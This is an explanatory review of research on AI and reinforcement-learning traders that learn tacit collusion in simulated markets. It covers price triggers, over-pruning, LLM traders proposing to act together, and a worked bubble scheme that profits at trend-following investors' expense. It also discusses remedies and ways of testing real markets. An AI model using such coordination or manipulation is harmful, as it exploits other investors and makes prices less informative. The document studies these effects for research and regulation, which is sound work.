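GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as the competitive benchmark predicts, both alone and with one or two rivals, but its profit index in the deep market was −0.78. The traders' measured profit was 10 per cent below the competitive level, with a margin of error of 17 percentage points. A two-trader cartel earns only 12.5 per cent more than competitors, so luck over a short run can move the index by more than its full range.

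Across 140 deviation tests of trained and untrained language models with no instruction to punish, Tran and Yu found a significant response in two, when chance alone would produce about three. None of the 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders, the most informative ones, showed punishment. A typical test in this group could detect a response of 0.06 after a best-reply deviation, far below the 0.34 response of Qwen3-8B traders told to punish.

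The researchers also let Qwen3-8B traders send each other one message per period. Around four in five messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded to a deviation. The pairs traded much more heavily than competitors would, and lost money. An investigator could therefore find plenty of communication between traders who show none of the restraint it is supposed to produce.

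### What the tests could miss

The trained models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and they trained for only about 100,000 periods of play, while Q-learning programs train for millions. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn to punish. The most recent model in the tests, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026 and played only ten sessions of 60 periods in each market, at a low reasoning setting. Tran and Yu didn't test other developers' leading models, or trading agents that can use tools.

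Their main language-model runs also fix the price rule, so any extra profit from restraint comes from the market maker rather than the noise traders. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano traded much the same when the market maker could adapt, but the researchers didn't repeat every experiment this way.

A single-period deviation may also be too brief to provoke a response. Some traders might respond only after a rival has traded heavily several times, or only to a very large order. The two-standard-deviation shift and the runs with visible orders reduce this risk but do not remove it. A stricter test would force one trader to trade heavily for several periods in a row.

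Nobody can copy a live market and everyone in it the way a simulation can be copied. Tran and Yu instead suggest testing a trading program in a replica of its market or comparing deviations across similar real markets, though the results would be less precise.

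## What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

In real markets, unlike the simulated ones, assets trade for longer than one period, informed traders know different things, and new informed traders can enter. The traders' programs also come from different firms and have less time to learn. Some of these differences should weaken price triggers but strengthen over-pruning, and researchers have tested only a few of them.

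### Assets that last longer

In the main study, an asset pays out as soon as trading ends, so information that the speculators hold back never reaches its price. If trading continued, they could keep buying while the price was below the asset's value, so holding back would mostly delay the information. The delay would end quickly if the speculators began to compete, since in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model, competitors with the same information reveal it almost at once.

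If an asset is lasting, traders can also profit by pushing its price up and then selling to investors who buy because it has risen. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up study with Goldstein and Ji, examines this possibility. Its market contains informed speculators, arbitrageurs who face trading constraints, and positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls.

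A simplified example without the arbitrageurs shows how the scheme works. Suppose an asset will eventually pay one unit more than average, and its price is one unit above average for every 500 units that speculators and feedback investors hold in total.

1. Two speculators buy 250 units each. The price rises by 1.00 and now equals the asset's value.

2. The feedback investors respond by buying 750 units for each unit by which the price has risen. The speculators sell all 500 of their units at the same time, and the price climbs to 1.50 above average.

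3. The asset pays out 1.00 above average. The feedback investors lose 0.50 on each of their 750 units.

Each speculator earns 125, twice what it would earn in a cartel that held the asset until it paid out. If only one had bought 250 units, the price would have risen to 0.50 and then 0.75, and that speculator would have earned 62.5. Each speculator therefore gains when the other buys heavily, whereas in the one-period market it is worse off. The scheme needs strong feedback, because the speculators would have to sell for less than they had paid if the investors bought fewer than 500 units for each unit of price rise.

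Dou identifies two obstacles to this kind of coordination. Once a large bubble has formed, each trader wants to sell before the others do, so they no longer have an incentive to follow the plan. If no large bubble forms, they have no effective way to punish whoever failed to help create it.

The programs in the follow-up study overcame both obstacles without communicating, using rules that build on price triggers. When feedback trading was strong, they learned to create bubbles and profit from them. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the main study's programs as reactive because they only respond to past outcomes. The follow-up study's programs use "coupled" Q-learning, which gives them some structure for anticipating how events will unfold. In Goldstein's account, reactive programs in the same market did not produce the bubbles.

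Prices also become less accurate in the follow-up. In the main study, the price moves too little when the asset's value changes, but in the follow-up it moves too far and then returns to the value as the speculators sell, which makes the market more volatile. The main losers in the follow-up are investors who follow trends, whereas the information-insensitive investors in the main study lose by trading against trends.

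*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for markets in which a formula sets the price. Learning agents in these markets can also amplify the trades of positive-feedback investors, and whether they do can depend on where their learning starts.

### Information that is imperfect or not shared

Every speculator in the main study knows the asset's value exactly. At a profit index of 0.75, a speculator orders about 146 units for each unit of difference in value. If each speculator instead estimated the value with an independent error that had a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical error would shift its order by about 15 units. A rival inferring that order from the price could mistake the error for a deviation. In the simulations, noise orders of that size caused a switch from price triggers to over-pruning in many sessions.

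The error also makes profits riskier. It changes the margin on every unit by about 0.1, as much as noise orders with a standard deviation of 50 would with ξ = 500. This adds the most risk to large orders, so imperfect information should strengthen over-pruning, even if all the speculators made the same error. A shared error would do less damage to price triggers, provided the programs stored their last estimate as well as the last price.

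The models also hold constant how much the traders know, although AI may help them learn more. Gufler and Sangiorgi cite evidence that machine learning can make share prices more informative by extracting better predictions from data. Better information could offset the effect of restraint. In the two-trader example, a cartel that knows an asset is worth 1.00 more than average raises the price by 0.50. Two competitors who had discovered only 0.75 of that difference would raise the price by the same amount.

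However, learning from data can reduce the information in prices even when traders don't restrain their trading. *Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which traders receive different, imprecise signals about an asset's value and also learn from its price. Each trader is too small to move the price, so none can gain by trading less.

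The traders interpret their data with a Chow–Liu tree, a standard method that keeps only the strongest links between variables. In the simplest case, the variables are the asset's value, the trader's signal and the price, and the method keeps the two strongest of their three correlations.

Prices must remain uninformative enough for some traders to keep using their private signals. If the price revealed almost all the private information, the value and the signal would each be more closely correlated with the price than with each other. The algorithm would then ignore the link between signal and value, and traders would look only at the price. But if nobody traded on a private signal, demand could not adjust to random changes in supply, and the market would not clear.

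For example, suppose there are two signals, each with an error that has the same variance as the value, and the price reflects both equally. With fully rational traders, the price would remove up to two-thirds of the uncertainty about the value as noise disappeared. With the trees, it could remove at most half, because the price could not be a better guide to the value than either signal alone.

This loss comes from misreading prices, so measures against collusion would not prevent it. Ellis and colleagues chose the algorithm partly because they could solve its equilibrium exactly. The algorithm is much simpler than a neural network, which can represent more of the links between variables.

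Human traders may also have information that programs lack. Goldstein describes work in progress on markets where programs are better at learning from prices but people have other sources. Early theoretical results suggest that people may keep an advantage in many cases. If they traded on their information, they would add informed competition that the main study leaves out.

### More traders and newcomers

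In the main study the number of speculators is fixed, so their extra profit cannot draw in new ones. Suppose two speculators each buy 125 units, as a cartel would, and a third trader learns the asset's value. The newcomer's best order is also 125 units. Together they buy 375 units, the price rises by 0.75 instead of 0.50, and each earns 31.3. This is the competitive outcome for three traders, and one newcomer is enough to produce it even though the original two don't change their orders.

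The original pair's restraint also makes entry more attractive, since the newcomer would have earned only 13.9 at first if the two had been competing. To restore a cartel, all three would have to cut their orders to 83, and a fourth trader would then have the same opportunity. Restraint should therefore last longest where information is too expensive or too exclusive for others to obtain.

A large number of traders may not be enough to end restraint, as Pastushkov's market shows. In it, 100 traders decide whether to buy information, and each can invest 100, 75, 50, 25 or 1 per cent of its wealth with or without it, which gives ten strategies. The traders split a fixed number of shares in proportion to the money each commits. The price is the total committed divided by the number of shares, up to the most that the traders think a share is worth.

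Suppose two informed traders compete for 100 shares that will each pay 30, or 3,000 in total. If interest rates are zero, each trader does best by committing 750. The price is then 15, and each trader gets 50 shares worth 1,500, for a profit of 750. If both committed almost nothing, each would still get 50 shares and would earn nearly 1,500, at the expense of whoever was selling.

With 100 informed traders who have enough money, the same calculation gives a competitive price of 29.70, or 99 per cent of the payoff. Yet Pastushkov found that prices often remained non-competitive even with this many traders. The traders use a bandit algorithm that doesn't observe past prices, so they cannot be punishing one another.

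Over-pruning may not be the cause either. The algorithm gives extra credit to strategies it has seldom tried, which is close to one of the remedies Haupt and Narayanan describe, so over-pruning should be weaker here than in the main study. Some of the restraint may come from the coarse choice of strategies or from all the traders learning at once.

Other evidence suggests that the number of competitors matters. Pastushkov recounts a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues in which learning market makers priced competitively once there were five or more of them. The market makers also learned slowly, and Cartea's group concluded that this kind of restraint in pricing was too unlikely in financial markets to concern regulators.

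### Programs that differ

In the same study by Cartea and colleagues, traders seemed to show restraint only if they used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time. Over-pruning could have a similar requirement. In the earlier worked example, two programs kept their restraint only because the same unlucky noise orders made both abandon large orders. Programs that learn at different speeds, or that start in different years, would be less likely to make the same mistakes at the same time.

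Price triggers also require some similarity between the programs, since each must trade heavily after roughly the same prices as its rival. But the programs don't have to be identical. Goldstein, a coauthor of the main study, argues in the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that interaction can make programs more alike. In the main study, programs learned to match each other's forgetting rate.

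The experiments cover only small differences between traders. Dou and colleagues varied the forgetting rate, but both traders still used Q-learning with the same state and the same kind of menu. A market in which one firm uses Q-learning, another uses a neural network and another employs people would be a much harder test.

### Programs that have less time to learn

The programs in the main study took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to converge. How long this would take in a live market depends on the length of a period. The table assumes that the market is open for six and a half hours a day, 252 days a year:

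| Length of one period | 20 million periods | 50 billion periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 5.6 hours | 8.5 years |
| 1 second | 3.4 years | 8,500 years |
| 1 minute | 200 years | 500,000 years |

Only very fast traders could learn this way with real money, and the market would have to stay the same while they learned. Placing random orders to learn would also be expensive. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds can train their programs in simulated markets first, as developers train self-driving cars in virtual environments. They don't name any funds that do this.

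Simulators give programs enough time to learn, but what a program learns depends on who else is in the simulator. If a firm trains its program on recorded prices, no rival can respond to its orders, so the program cannot learn that rivals punish heavy trading. It could still learn to avoid large orders, since Tran and Yu found over-pruning in a trader with no rival. If the firm trains several copies together, they may learn price triggers, but the program will later face rivals that have learned different responses or none.

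AI traders can keep holding back even when their rivals no longer punish heavy trading. In Tran and Yu's experiment, language models that had trained against a punishing rival still held back when paired with a copy that didn't punish. This restraint lasts only while the rivals also hold back and the program doesn't keep learning. A program that kept learning in the live market might discover that heavy trading had become profitable.

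Goldstein argues that experiments with programs apply more readily to the real world than experiments with people, because a program's behavior doesn't depend on whether it is in a laboratory. This is true of a table of Q-values, which gives the same response to the same prices anywhere. But the simulated market may still differ from a real one, and how much the programs hold back in trading depends heavily on how the market works.

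### What is known about live use

Public evidence confirms that reinforcement learning is used in live markets, but there is little public evidence about its use by informed traders. Dou and colleagues cite a Nasdaq order type, which is a set of instructions that the exchange offers for handling customers' orders. It doesn't show that hedge funds use reinforcement learning to decide how heavily to trade on private information. Dou and colleagues also mention that large digital platforms offer trading bots based on reinforcement learning.

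In the Wharton interview, Dou cites a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee, which found that hedge funds increasingly rely on AI to inform or make trading decisions. But "AI" covers much more than reinforcement learning. For example, a program that uses AI to predict prices from news reports doesn't have to learn from its own trading profits. If it doesn't, neither of the main study's mechanisms would apply to it.

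### Remedies for each mechanism

Price triggers work only if the programs remember past prices. When the programs could not remember the last price, the profit index in the low-noise market fell to zero. A rule against using recent prices would therefore remove this kind of restraint in the simulation. In practice, the rule would be hard to enforce, and traders have many legitimate reasons to look at past prices.

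Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the memory or complexity of algorithms could make over-pruning worse. Whether it would depends on which kind of memory is limited. Programs that forgot their past results faster held back more in the high-noise market. But a program that does not use past prices has a smaller table to fill, which should make over-pruning less likely. The zero index in the low-noise market also shows no sign that over-pruning replaced price triggers, although noise there was too low to cause much over-pruning.

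The remedy for over-pruning is better learning, such as a lower forgetting rate or the counterfactual updates that removed the restraint in Tran and Yu's market. Firms have some reason to adopt these improvements anyway, because the better learner earns more at first.

Better learning could make price triggers easier to sustain, but probably not at every noise level. The main risk is that programs that learned better might use price triggers more at intermediate levels, with σu between about 3 and 32, where rational traders could sustain full restraint but the programs used triggers less often.

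More competition should help against both mechanisms. In the Wharton interview, Goldstein names concentrated AI technology and exclusive control of data among the conditions that make restraint easier, and suggests that regulators could act on them. A regulator could give more traders access to the same data without knowing which mechanism was at work. In the earlier example, adding a third informed trader raised the price from 0.50 to 0.75 above average. However, traders have less reason to pay for information that others can easily get.

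None of these measures would necessarily prevent the bubbles in the follow-up study. Adding informed traders might even make the bubbles larger, because each speculator in that market gains when others also buy.

### What a test in real markets would need

No study has yet used real market data to measure how much information prices lose because learning programs trade with restraint. Goldstein explains that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

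The existing evidence is about other questions. Aldridge reviews research showing that earlier algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. High-frequency traders also traded against temporary pricing errors, although they amplified the Flash Crash of May 2010. These results show that automation can improve prices, but most of those algorithms followed rules that people had written, so the results don't show what happens when programs learn from one another's effect on the price.

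Real traders have also kept prices uncompetitive without computers. Pastushkov cites Christie and Schultz, who found in 1994 that Nasdaq market makers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. As Pastushkov notes, however, uncompetitive prices alone don't prove collusion in the narrow sense, and it is hard to tell from market data whether anyone would have punished a deviation.

A direct test would need records that link each order to a firm and show which firms use learning programs, as well as a measure of the asset's true value. Options and futures near expiry would suit this test because their payoffs soon reveal their value. Researchers could then estimate how much each firm traded per unit of difference between value and price.

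The hardest part would be estimating how the informed traders would have traded if they had competed. The estimate depends on the number of informed traders, which nobody observes directly. Suppose two traders compete and buy 333 units in total, but a researcher believes there are three. Three competitors would buy 375 units and a cartel 250, so the researcher would calculate an intensity index of one third even though the traders had not held back at all.

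Studying changes over time would help avoid this problem. If a firm's program stopped working for a day, for example, researchers could see how its rivals' trading changed. A large order from a trader with no private information could serve as the unexpected noise order in the main study. If informed traders then traded more heavily on the next asset, this would point to price triggers. If they didn't respond, this would fit over-pruning, but it would also fit ordinary competition, so researchers would still need a good estimate of the competitive order.

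According to *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, regulators would also need to look at sequences of prices rather than single moments. A suitable method is the variance-ratio test, which compares the variance of price changes over longer and shorter intervals. If successive daily changes are unrelated, two-day changes have twice the variance of one-day changes. Trends raise this ratio and reversals lower it. The test might detect the rise and fall of a bubble, but not steady restraint through over-pruning, which leaves no pattern from one period to the next.

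Until better data are available, researchers could make the simulations more realistic. Dou and colleagues, who call their study a proof of concept, propose estimating the simulated market's parameters from real data and using more advanced learning programs. This would show how large the effect might be in a particular market, but not whether traders there are already holding back.
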